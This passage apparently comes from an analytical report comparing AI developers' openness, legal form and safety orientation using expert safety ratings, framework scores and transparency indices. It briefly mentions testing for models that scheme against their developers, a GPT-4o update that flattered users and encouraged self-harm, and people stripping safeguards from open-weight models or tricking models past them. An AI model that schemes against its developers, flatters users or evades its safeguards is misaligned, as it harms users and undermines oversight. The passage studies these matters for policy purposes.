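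Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a nonprofit that publishes the weights, data and code of its OLMo language models. Its case for openness is that universities and nonprofit institutes need open models and datasets to keep taking part in advanced AI research. LAION is a German nonprofit that publishes datasets and models, and is best known for a 2022 collection of more than five billion image links paired with captions. Neither organisation ranks preventing harm above its other aims.

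LawZero is safety-oriented, as its founding statement makes clear, but it is closed mainly because it has not finished anything. In July 2026 it was still training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without acting in it (LawZero, 2026). Managers said the result might be a guardrail attached to other companies' models or a completely new model (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). LawZero could therefore become open with its first release.

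The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small Californian nonprofit that for years studied the theory of keeping very capable AI under control. In November 2018, MIRI (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to the question of how openly to discuss potentially dangerous work.

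MIRI's main argument was that nobody can tell in advance which ideas about safety will also make AI more powerful. It compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy without making them faster, so publishing an idea like it would carry little risk. Probability theory was central to discovering machine learning methods that can recognise a picture of a cat, though it can't do so by itself. A new idea about safety might resemble either one, and it could take years to find out which. MIRI concluded that it should delay releases, possibly for a very long time.

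The institute also had a more practical reason for the policy. Its researchers reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they could say an idea aloud before working out whether it was dangerous. MIRI also believed that outsiders would lose little, because its unfinished theories were of no practical use to them yet. It expected substantial drawbacks, including harder recruitment and fundraising and less useful criticism from other scientists, but still thought its research would speed up overall. That prediction is hard to check because the supporting evidence came from MIRI's own staff and the policy kept most results private.

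MIRI acknowledged that people naturally expect a nonprofit to do good by publishing. Its policy is a clear counterexample to the idea that nonprofits share their work, and MIRI adopted the policy in large part out of concern about safety. MIRI therefore shows that a nonprofit can be both closed and focused on safety, but it had no flagship model whose testing anyone could rate, and it has since turned mainly to policy and public communication.

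The last nonprofit, MITRE, runs research centres for the US government. It exists to serve the public in many technical fields, and its work for government clients can remain unpublished. It may not count as an AI developer, though, because it offers the public no general-purpose model of its own.

OpenAI in February 2019 seems a better candidate for the same combination, because it was withholding the full GPT-2. But the best model it offered publicly was briefly the small GPT-2, which anyone could download. OpenAI would count as closed at that date if the classification were based on the best model a developer had built.

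### The companies

Z.ai, a Chinese company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University, comes closest to being an open, safety-first company. It releases the weights of its main models, and it wrote the 2026 risk framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise working on AI safety. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for investigating dangerous capabilities in open-weight models than in closed ones, because developers can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model after release.

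The 2026 framework is evidence of interest in safety, but it is not a founding document. Z.ai's description of itself in the same publication mentions building AGI and developing large models in China, but not safety. By a strict reading, Z.ai belongs with DeepSeek, and no company in the table clearly combines an open flagship with a safety-first purpose.

DeepSeek is easier to place because its flagship, R1, was open-weight and its stated goal is to build AGI. Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 4, IBM's Granite 3.3 and AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.6 were also available to download, and none of these companies was founded primarily to prevent AI harm.

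Anthropic's classification depends on how much weight a reader gives to the word "responsible" in its corporate purpose. Its lawyers' account for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance supports the safety-first reading, saying that the founders wanted a legal structure that could "commit the company to safety and responsibility" while allowing investors to profit. But the founders also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales, so a strict reader could conclude that safety is one of several aims. Google DeepMind also says that it wants to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. The main difference is that Anthropic put the word "responsible" in its charter.

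Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has a much clearer founding statement. Ilya Sutskever, who had long expected AI developers to become less open, started it in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. Hetzner (2024) reported that his co-founders were Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. SSI described itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people. It planned to increase capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but did not say how it would judge whether safety was ahead.

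SSI is owned by private investors. The forecasting company FutureSearch, in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), lists investments of $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. The second round valued SSI at $32 billion. SSI employs about 50 people. FutureSearch found that it had released no model, product or paper in the 29 months to 14 November 2026.

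SSI may not stay silent, since Sutskever has said that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release. But FutureSearch estimated a 42 per cent chance that SSI would show the public nothing before the end of 2028.

SSI claims that its business model insulates it from short-term commercial pressures. Having no customers does remove one source of pressure, but investors can also exert pressure, and they may want something other than a quick profit. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that large technology companies often invest in AI startups for strategic reasons, such as early access to technology or new markets for their own products.

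SSI plans to use Nvidia's chips and expects Nvidia's investment to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). LawZero announced a donation of Nvidia computing the day after SSI announced the investment. LawZero is a nonprofit, so it had no shares to give in return, but both safety-first laboratories now rely on Nvidia.

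Midjourney, which makes an image generator, fits the last combination well. It is a company, it offers its flagship model only through its own service, and its stated aim is to expand human imagination. It is less useful for comparing safety practices, because an image generator poses different dangers from a language model that can write code or answer questions about biology.

### Developers near a boundary

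OpenAI falls in the same combination as Midjourney, but it is close to the boundary on all three properties. The foundation that controls it also holds a stake that the Future of Life Institute reports as worth about $130 billion. OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025 but kept its flagship closed. The nonprofit's mission, as Delaware News (2025) describes it, includes "the safe development and distribution" of AGI but does not put safety before the spread of benefits.

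Google is closed because it sells access to Gemini, although it releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Meta was open at the end of 2025 because of Llama 4, but it has since switched to closed flagship models. xAI was closed with Grok 3, although it had released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, when it was still a benefit corporation.

Mistral has a reputation for openness, but Stanford CRFM's index treated Mistral Medium 3 as the company's flagship, and Mistral offered that model only as a service. In December 2025 Mistral published the weights of a larger model, Mistral Large 3. A study using the index's choice of flagship would count Mistral as closed, while one that looked at its releases a few weeks later could count it as open. Alibaba is hard to classify for the same reason, since by September 2025 it had both a closed model, Qwen3-Max, and the open Qwen 3 family.

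### How the properties go together

If EleutherAI and Z.ai are moved to the combinations they fit on a strict reading, only four of the 21 developers in the table are safety-first: LawZero, MIRI, SSI and Anthropic. All four are closed. Of the other 17, nine are open and eight are closed.

Legal form has little connection with openness in this table. Three of the six nonprofits are open, and so are six of the 15 companies. But these counts don't measure how common each combination is among AI developers, because the table deliberately includes organisations that fit unusual combinations. A list of the largest developers would look different. All 13 developers in the Stanford index are companies, as are all eight whose legal form the Future of Life Institute describes, so neither list can be used to test whether nonprofits behave differently from companies.

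The pattern also depends on where the boundaries are:

- **Grouping PBCs with nonprofits** moves Anthropic beside LawZero and OpenAI beside MITRE. OpenAI would then give the nonprofit, closed, not safety-first combination an occupant with a model to assess. SSI would be the only safety-first company left on the for-profit side, which has 13 members, compared with three safety-first developers among eight on the other side.
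- **Counting any open-weight release as open** moves OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral. At least 13 of the 17 developers that don't put safety first would be open, while all four safety-first developers would still be closed.
- **Counting only fully open flagships** leaves EleutherAI, Ai2 and LAION as the open developers, so every open developer would be a nonprofit. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) makes the case that science and society need this fuller kind of openness.

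Researchers could choose any of these boundaries for sensible reasons, and their choice would determine which two properties appear to go together. PBC status has limited legal effect, as Weiss also stresses, and this is a fairly good reason to leave PBCs with other companies. Classifying developers by whether people without a financial stake have some control would reclassify both Anthropic and OpenAI, but not an ordinary PBC.

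Some of the overlap has lasting causes. Concern about safety can lead a developer to secrecy, as it did at MIRI. Founders' concern about safety can also partly determine a developer's legal form. Fan and Nguyen attribute the unusual corporate structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to such concerns.

Frontier models need "private complements such as compute and energy" (*If open source is to win, it must go public*, 2025). Nonprofits usually have less money for these, so comparing developers by legal form partly means comparing small ones with large ones. For example, the nonprofit EleutherAI has 15 staff, while the for-profit SSI has raised about $8 billion.

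### Why a dozen companies can't separate two effects

Suppose that 12 invented companies receive scores for their safety practices. Six are safety-first, and five of those are closed. The other six don't put safety first, and five of those are open. Companies start with 40 points, and three explanations of what earns the remaining points predict these scores:

| Companies | Safety-first purpose adds 20 | Closed flagship adds 20 | Each adds 10 |
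|---|---|---|---|
| Five safety-first and closed | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Five open and not safety-first | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One safety-first and open | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| One closed and not safety-first | 40 | 60 | 50 |

Ten of the 12 companies have the same score under every explanation. Their scores show that a safety-first purpose and a closed flagship together make a difference of about 20 points, but not how much each contributes. Only the other two companies can help separate the two effects.

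Two companies are too few, because scores also vary with budgets, staff and the reviewers' judgement. Suppose this variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points for each company. The gap between the two exceptional companies would then have a standard deviation of about 21 points. Even if a safety-first purpose explained everything, the closed company would score higher than the safety-first one about one time in six. A 20-point lead for the safety-first company would still be compatible with each property adding 10 points.

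Adjusting statistically for openness wouldn't solve the problem, because the adjustment would rely on the same two companies. Adding 20 more companies that are both closed and safety-first would make the estimate of the combined effect more precise, but how much of that effect comes from each property would remain just as uncertain.

Among companies that don't put safety first, six are open and seven are closed, judging openness by their flagship models. That is enough for a rough comparison, but three of the six open companies are Chinese and none of the closed ones are, so a difference between the two groups could come from national regulation or culture.

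The evidence on safety orientation is thinner still. Anthropic is the only safety-first developer with a flagship to assess, since LawZero, MIRI and SSI have none. If Anthropic does unusually well, the reason could be its purpose, its trust, its closed models, its PBC status or the people who work there. An open company with a clear safety-first purpose would be especially informative, as would a company that changed one property while keeping the others.

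## Expert ratings of safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is one of the few sources that rate many companies' safety practices by the same standards. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They used 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

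Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded only the domains close to their own field. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as zero. It kept the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed or whether a gap of a few tenths of a point is meaningful.

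| Company | Score | Mission guardian | Flagship | Country | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Closed | US | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Closed | US | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | No | Closed | US (owner) | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | No | Arguable | US | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | Open | China | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | Arguable | China | No |
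| xAI | 0.65 | No | Closed | US | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | Open | China | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | Arguable | France | No |

Even Anthropic's score is only a C+, and the bottom three companies failed.

### The scores by legal form

The two companies with mission guardians, Anthropic and OpenAI, average 2.47, and the other seven average 0.93. The two with guardians rank first and second, which would happen one time in 36 if the nine companies were ranked at random.

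The two companies aren't independent cases, which weakens that evidence. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the companies share some early staff and ideas about AI risk. They are also the only two PBCs of the nine, so the scores can't separate any effect of guardians from any effect of PBC status. If legal form affected the scores at all, guardians are the more likely cause, because PBC status has so little legal force.

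Google DeepMind is the main reason to doubt that having a guardian explains the higher scores. It belongs to an ordinary company and has no guardian, yet it scored only 0.27 points below OpenAI. The other six companies without guardians average 0.75, so Google DeepMind's score is much closer to those of the companies with guardians.

The institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were. None of them is a nonprofit, so the scores are not evidence of whether nonprofit developers are more careful.

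### The scores by openness and purpose

Of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI clearly had closed flagship models when the institute stopped collecting evidence, and DeepSeek and Z.ai clearly had open ones. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral are harder to place because each has had both open and closed leading models.

The closed group has the higher average under all eight ways of classifying those three companies. Its lead ranges from 0.58 points, if Meta is the only one of the three counted as open, to 1.15 points, if Alibaba and Mistral are counted as open and Meta as closed.

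xAI doesn't fit this pattern, because it is closed and scored below Z.ai, an open company. xAI and Google DeepMind are also the same on all three properties: both are for-profit without a guardian, both keep their flagships closed, and neither puts safety first in its founding documents. Their scores still differ by 1.36 points, which is more than the largest gap between open and closed companies. Something other than the three properties must therefore account for a large part of the differences in the index.

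Anthropic is the only developer with a reasonable claim to be safety-first. It scored 2.66, while the other eight averaged 1.10. A scale with more than two levels seems to fit the scores better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose stated aims mention safety or responsibility without putting it first, averaged 2.15, between Anthropic and the remaining six.

This neat order is suspect. Many companies use words like "responsible", and a reader who already knows that Google DeepMind scored well may take its wording more seriously. The same reader might have counted xAI's old public-benefit purpose as a safety aim if xAI had scored higher.

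### Properties that count towards the grade

Legal form counts toward the governance score through "Company Structure and Mandate", one of that domain's four indicators. The other three concern whistleblower protection. Using the overall score to compare legal forms is therefore partly circular.

Openness counts against a company in the current harms domain because one of the domain's nine indicators is whether the company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples). A company that sells access to a closed model can restrict fine-tuning, but one that publishes the weights can't control what people do with their copies.

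Safety orientation also raises a company's score. In the information sharing domain, the institute considers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The leaders of a company founded to prevent AI harm are more likely to at least acknowledge the risks, regardless of the quality of the company's testing.

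A rough check is to leave out the affected domains and see whether the order changes. The institute publishes a letter grade for each domain, which can be converted back to a number. Because the letter grades are rounded, the averages below are slightly lower than the published scores.

| Company | All six domains | Without governance | Without governance or current harms | Risk assessment alone |
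|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.46 | 2.40 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.15 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.00 | C+ |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.08 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.43 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.43 | F |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.68 | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 | F |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 | F |

Leaving out the governance scores hardly changes the order. The lead of the two companies with guardians over the other seven shrinks only from 1.60 to 1.53 points. This is a fairly severe test because it also removes the whistleblowing indicators, which concern what companies do. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy.

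The penalty for openness doesn't explain the low scores of open companies either. Excluding the governance domain, the four clearly closed companies lead Z.ai and DeepSeek by 1.30 points, and excluding current harms as well widens the lead to 1.51. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in current harms, one of their best grades, because the domain relies heavily on standard tests of how models behave. Meta got a D- there. xAI got an F, partly because people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

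In risk assessment, the fairest domain for comparing legal forms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+. The institute put OpenAI slightly ahead because it ran broader tests and used outside testers, and one expert praised Anthropic's tests for models that scheme against their developers. The companies with a guardian therefore had almost no advantage over Google DeepMind, as would be expected from the law.

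Governance accounts for about a third of Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind in the six-domain averages. Most of the rest comes from the domains of current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing. A guardian could have influenced some of that work, but so could the company's founders and staff.

The experts noticed a difference in who can stop a release. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without its executives' agreement. But they criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. An oversight body above the executives doesn't necessarily give more power to the safety staff below them.

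An F for risk assessment may also mean that a company published nothing for the experts to assess. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. DeepSeek might run careful tests and keep the results private. That seems unlikely to fully explain its grade, but it remains possible. The grades therefore partly measure transparency, even in the domain best suited to studying safety.

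### A separate rating of safety frameworks

A more detailed rating from December 2025 covers only what companies have promised in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk.

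They used 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, with 0 meaning that its framework did not mention the subject. A firm promise earned more than a phrase like "we may consider". The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who makes and checks decisions. One of two researchers gave each first score, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Unlike the institute, they published the reasons for every score.

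Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24 per cent, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18 per cent, and xAI and Nvidia each scored 16. The coding start-up Magic scored 11 per cent, South Korea's Naver 10 and Canada's Cohere 8.

Five of these companies are also in the Future of Life Institute's index. Both ratings put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five, but they differ on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead by a single percentage point, so the two are practically level in their rating. They explain that Meta described more explicitly how its models might lead to a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind more often left itself room to decide later.

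The study improves the comparison by adding companies without guardians. The two with guardians average 33.5 per cent and the other ten average 16.2. Some of this lead could again be circular, because the study awarded marks for arrangements such as board oversight. Without the governance criteria, OpenAI would lead with about 33 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 29, and Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at 23. The two companies with guardians would still average twice as much as the rest.

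Meta's result also weakens the case against open developers. Meta still had an open flagship model in 2025, and its safety framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's and clearly higher than xAI's. Releasing weights evidently didn't prevent Meta from writing a policy as detailed as those of some closed competitors.

The two ratings are not independent, so their agreement is less impressive. The institute's experts chose the grades for its safety frameworks domain, but they used SaferAI's list of indicators and the evidence SaferAI had gathered. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place.

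The documents also changed between the two ratings. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, while the institute's experts read a later version and criticised its weaker promise to pause. The institute's experts still gave Anthropic the best grade for frameworks, a B-.

Ratings of safety frameworks can also show only which companies are willing to make public commitments, not which ones keep them. xAI promised to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Its draft framework had set specific limits on capabilities, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then it had already released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft limits in tests of hacking ability.

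### Country, size and the survey

If Meta counts as closed and both Alibaba and Mistral count as open, the five closed companies in the index are the five with US owners. The US companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74, while Mistral scored 0.33. With that classification, the index can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of US ownership.

A developer's country probably matters. Chinese companies have to register their algorithms, assess the security of some services before launch and label AI-generated content. They can be fined or lose their licence if they don't comply. The institute suggests that these rules may be one reason they make fewer of the voluntary promises that are common in the United States. It gave the experts a summary of the Chinese rules so they could take the difference into account. But no binding national rule in China specifically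 covers the most extreme risks, so following the law wouldn't explain a lack of tests for them.

A company's country doesn't fully explain its score either. The US companies' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, almost the full range of the index. Mistral, which is subject to the European Union's AI rules, finished last.

Size is a weaker explanation. The best testing may require money, and small companies such as Mistral and DeepSeek have less to spend on it than Google does, but plenty of companies with money don't do it. Meta and Alibaba are enormous, and they scored only 1.32 and 0.87. In the study of frameworks, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia scored about half as much as Anthropic and OpenAI, although writing a policy costs them very little.

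The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, with an average score of 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that didn't answer. A random ordering would produce this split once in 126 times, though only 0.01 points separate Z.ai in fifth place from Alibaba in sixth.

Part of this connection comes from how companies are scored. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers can reveal good practices that a company hasn't published. Google DeepMind and Meta earned credit for whistleblowing arrangements partly through their answers. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The scandal over Grok's images probably accounts for some of that fall. Companies that do more safety work also have more to report, so answering may be a sign of a careful company as well as a way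 to raise its score.

The three leaders' strength in safety research may matter more than their legal form. The experts rated them above the rest on existential safety because they had longer records of safety research and supported outside researchers. Safety researchers can design tests, write frameworks and argue against a release. If having such people explains the ratings, Google DeepMind's score is no longer an exception. But safety research is itself part of safety practice, so this explanation leaves open why some companies built strong research teams and others didn't.

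### What two departing employees said

In autumn 2026, two people resigned from the top-rated companies and publicly criticised them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a post on X, quoted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he said both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

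Coxon criticised Anthropic's current practices less. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors (reported by Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may not have seen much of its safety work. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

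Coxon's main objection was to Anthropic's strategy. 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes his answers to questions on X a week after he resigned. He argued that Anthropic had largely started the latest race towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, because its leaders thought the race was inevitable. He also thought Anthropic's pace had pushed OpenAI to drop side projects such as its video generator, Sora.

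If Coxon is right, a company with a safety-first purpose can make the world less safe even if it is careful. Leaders who believe a careful company must be at the front have a reason to speed up, and their competitors may then speed up too. Ratings of each company's own practices would not measure this effect. Its size is hard to know because OpenAI and Google had strong reasons to move quickly anyway.

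Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei also told CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, according to 凤凰网. He and Coxon therefore seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether a careful company should take part in the race.

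David Robinson's criticism is more directly about safety practices. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He also wrote that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

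OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson, a safety employee who resigned, argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as models became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed a model over safety concerns around the time Robinson left, which gives its reply some support.

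Reports like the ones Robinson worked on are a main source for the index's risk assessment grades. OpenAI did best in that domain, but Robinson, who led the writing of many of its reports, thinks the company is too hasty. Both judgements can be right, since a company can document its tests thoroughly and still leave too little time to act on them. The institute says that its focus on observable practices may lead it to undervalue safety culture, which Robinson says is broken at OpenAI. He is one former employee, though, and others who worked on the same launches may disagree.

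The resignations don't show that Anthropic and OpenAI are less careful than companies with lower scores. People who worry about AI are more likely to join a company that talks about safety, and more likely to leave in protest if it disappoints them. The experts found no reported whistleblowing or retaliation cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and they disagreed about how to interpret this. Staff there may have nothing to report, or may not feel free to speak. Mills notes that researchers have also left over safety at Google, which has no guardian.

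Coxon's and Robinson's criticisms are also compatible with the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in existential safety, but it was only a D+, and several of the experts described both companies as racing towards recursive self-improvement. Two months before Coxon resigned, David Krueger, one of the seven experts, called AI companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's website.

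## Open release, disclosure and safeguards

The experts who graded companies' safety practices had to rely mostly on what the companies published. Releasing a model's weights gives outsiders much more to examine, but they learn mainly about the model rather than the company behind it. Releasing weights also takes away some of the developer's means of preventing harm, so the developer can be less able to fix problems that outsiders find.

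### What outsiders can check

Researchers who have a model's weights can run it on their own computers as often as they like, without the developer's permission. They can compare its behaviour with the developer's claims and repeat a test months later on exactly the same model. A company that offers a model only as an online service can change it between tests.

Open weights also let interpretability researchers record and alter the calculations a model uses to turn a question into an answer. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary online services don't give enough access for some of this work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek's R1 with letting outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best of its time.

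In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, both through Moonshot's own service, with a content filter on, and by running the published weights on another company's computers without that filter. With a closed model, only the first test would have been possible. The version without the filter also had its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so differences between the results may not be due to the filter.

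Weights reveal much less about how the developer made a model than about what the model can do. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of the questions on a chemistry test correctly. Anyone with the weights can confirm the score, but will struggle to find out whether the model learned chemistry or was trained on the questions. Someone with the training data could search it for the questions.

A developer's claim to have removed dangerous material from the training data is also hard to check. Outsiders can test the model with questions about the subject, but a model that gives no useful answer may still contain the information and refuse to provide it. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a developer prove what it left out without publishing the rest. Casper and colleagues say that such proofs currently take far too much computation for large models.

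Researchers who had a model's training data and code could retrain the model without one group of documents and see whether a particular ability disappears. Companies rarely allow this. Stanford HAI names IBM as the only one of 13 large developers that described its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it and also gave outsiders access to it. Most fully open models come from nonprofits such as Ai2.

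Even a fully open model comes with no record of who uses it, what goes wrong, or who at the company could have stopped the release. Outsiders learn these things only if the company discloses them.

### What the developer gives up

A developer can withdraw a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone switch, and the fault would remain in products that other companies had built on the old one.

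A closed developer can monitor use as well. If one customer keeps asking for help with malicious software, the company can notice the pattern and close the account. A developer that releases its model openly receives no such information about copies that people run themselves. Its licence can forbid some uses, but it is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in Meta's licence.

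Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Many online services filter questions and answers, but anyone running the weights can leave those filters out. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this, sometimes by accident when someone adapts a model for a harmless purpose. Tse and colleagues add that one skilled group can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

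People can trick both open and closed models into ignoring their safeguards, but the developer of a closed model can respond by improving its filters, revoking access or shutting the system down. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) treats publishing the weights as the point at which a developer loses all these options.

The developer's best remaining protection is probably to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Casper and colleagues report evidence that removing a whole field, such as the biology relevant to weapons, from the training data makes a model harder to misuse even after further training. Removing rude text or examples of bad behaviour has less lasting effect. However, a model that knows nothing about a subject can still use a textbook the user supplies, and one attempt to filter the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective.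 Filtering is especially difficult for hacking, because people need much of the same knowledge to fix a weakness as to exploit it.

### Thirteen companies and 100 indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about the flagship model each had in May 2025, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Companies get points for disclosure alone, so a company could earn a point by publishing a risk test with alarming results.

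Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers collected public information about the other six. Two researchers separately scored every indicator and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. They discussed and settled their disagreements, then gave the companies a chance to respond.

| Company | Score | Flagship | Main customers | Prepared its own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open | Businesses | Yes |
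| Writer | 72 | Closed | Businesses | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Open | Businesses | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | Closed | Both | No |
| Google | 41 | Closed | Both | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | Closed | Businesses | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | Closed | Both | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Open | Both | No |
| Meta | 31 | Open | Consumers | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Open | Both | No |
| Mistral | 18 | Closed | Both | No |
| xAI | 14 | Closed | Both | No |
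| Midjourney | 14 | Closed | Consumers | No |

The average was 40.69. Companies often left out even basic facts. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models had cost to build, and no company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to show its model's abilities.

### Do open developers disclose more?

The five developers with open flagships average 50 points, and the eight with closed ones average about 35. Much of that lead comes from IBM, without which the open average falls to about 39. Leaving out Writer, the highest-scoring closed developer, would also be fair, and would lower the closed average to about 30. The median score, however, is lower for open developers (32) than for closed ones (37).

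Part of the lead also comes from how the index is designed. One indicator is whether the weights are public, and four more cover details such as the model's size and architecture, much of which anyone can work out from the weights. These five indicators account for 3.7 points of the 15-point gap. Leaving out IBM shrinks the gap to 3.9 points, of which they account for 3.5. Apart from IBM, open developers disclosed almost nothing more than closed developers did, beyond what comes with releasing a model's weights.

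Open developers also differ greatly in how much they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) singles out DeepSeek and Alibaba as scoring poorly despite releasing weights. These two and Meta average 30, while IBM and AI21 Labs average 81. The three best-known open developers disclosed more than closed developers on some topics and less on others.

| Share of indicators met | IBM and AI21 Labs | DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | Eight closed developers |
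|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer obtained its data | 96% | 22% | 18% |
| Computing used | 61% | 26% | 17% |
| The model's design | 88% | 75% | 13% |
| Risks | 80% | 13% | 28% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 70% | 7% | 40% |
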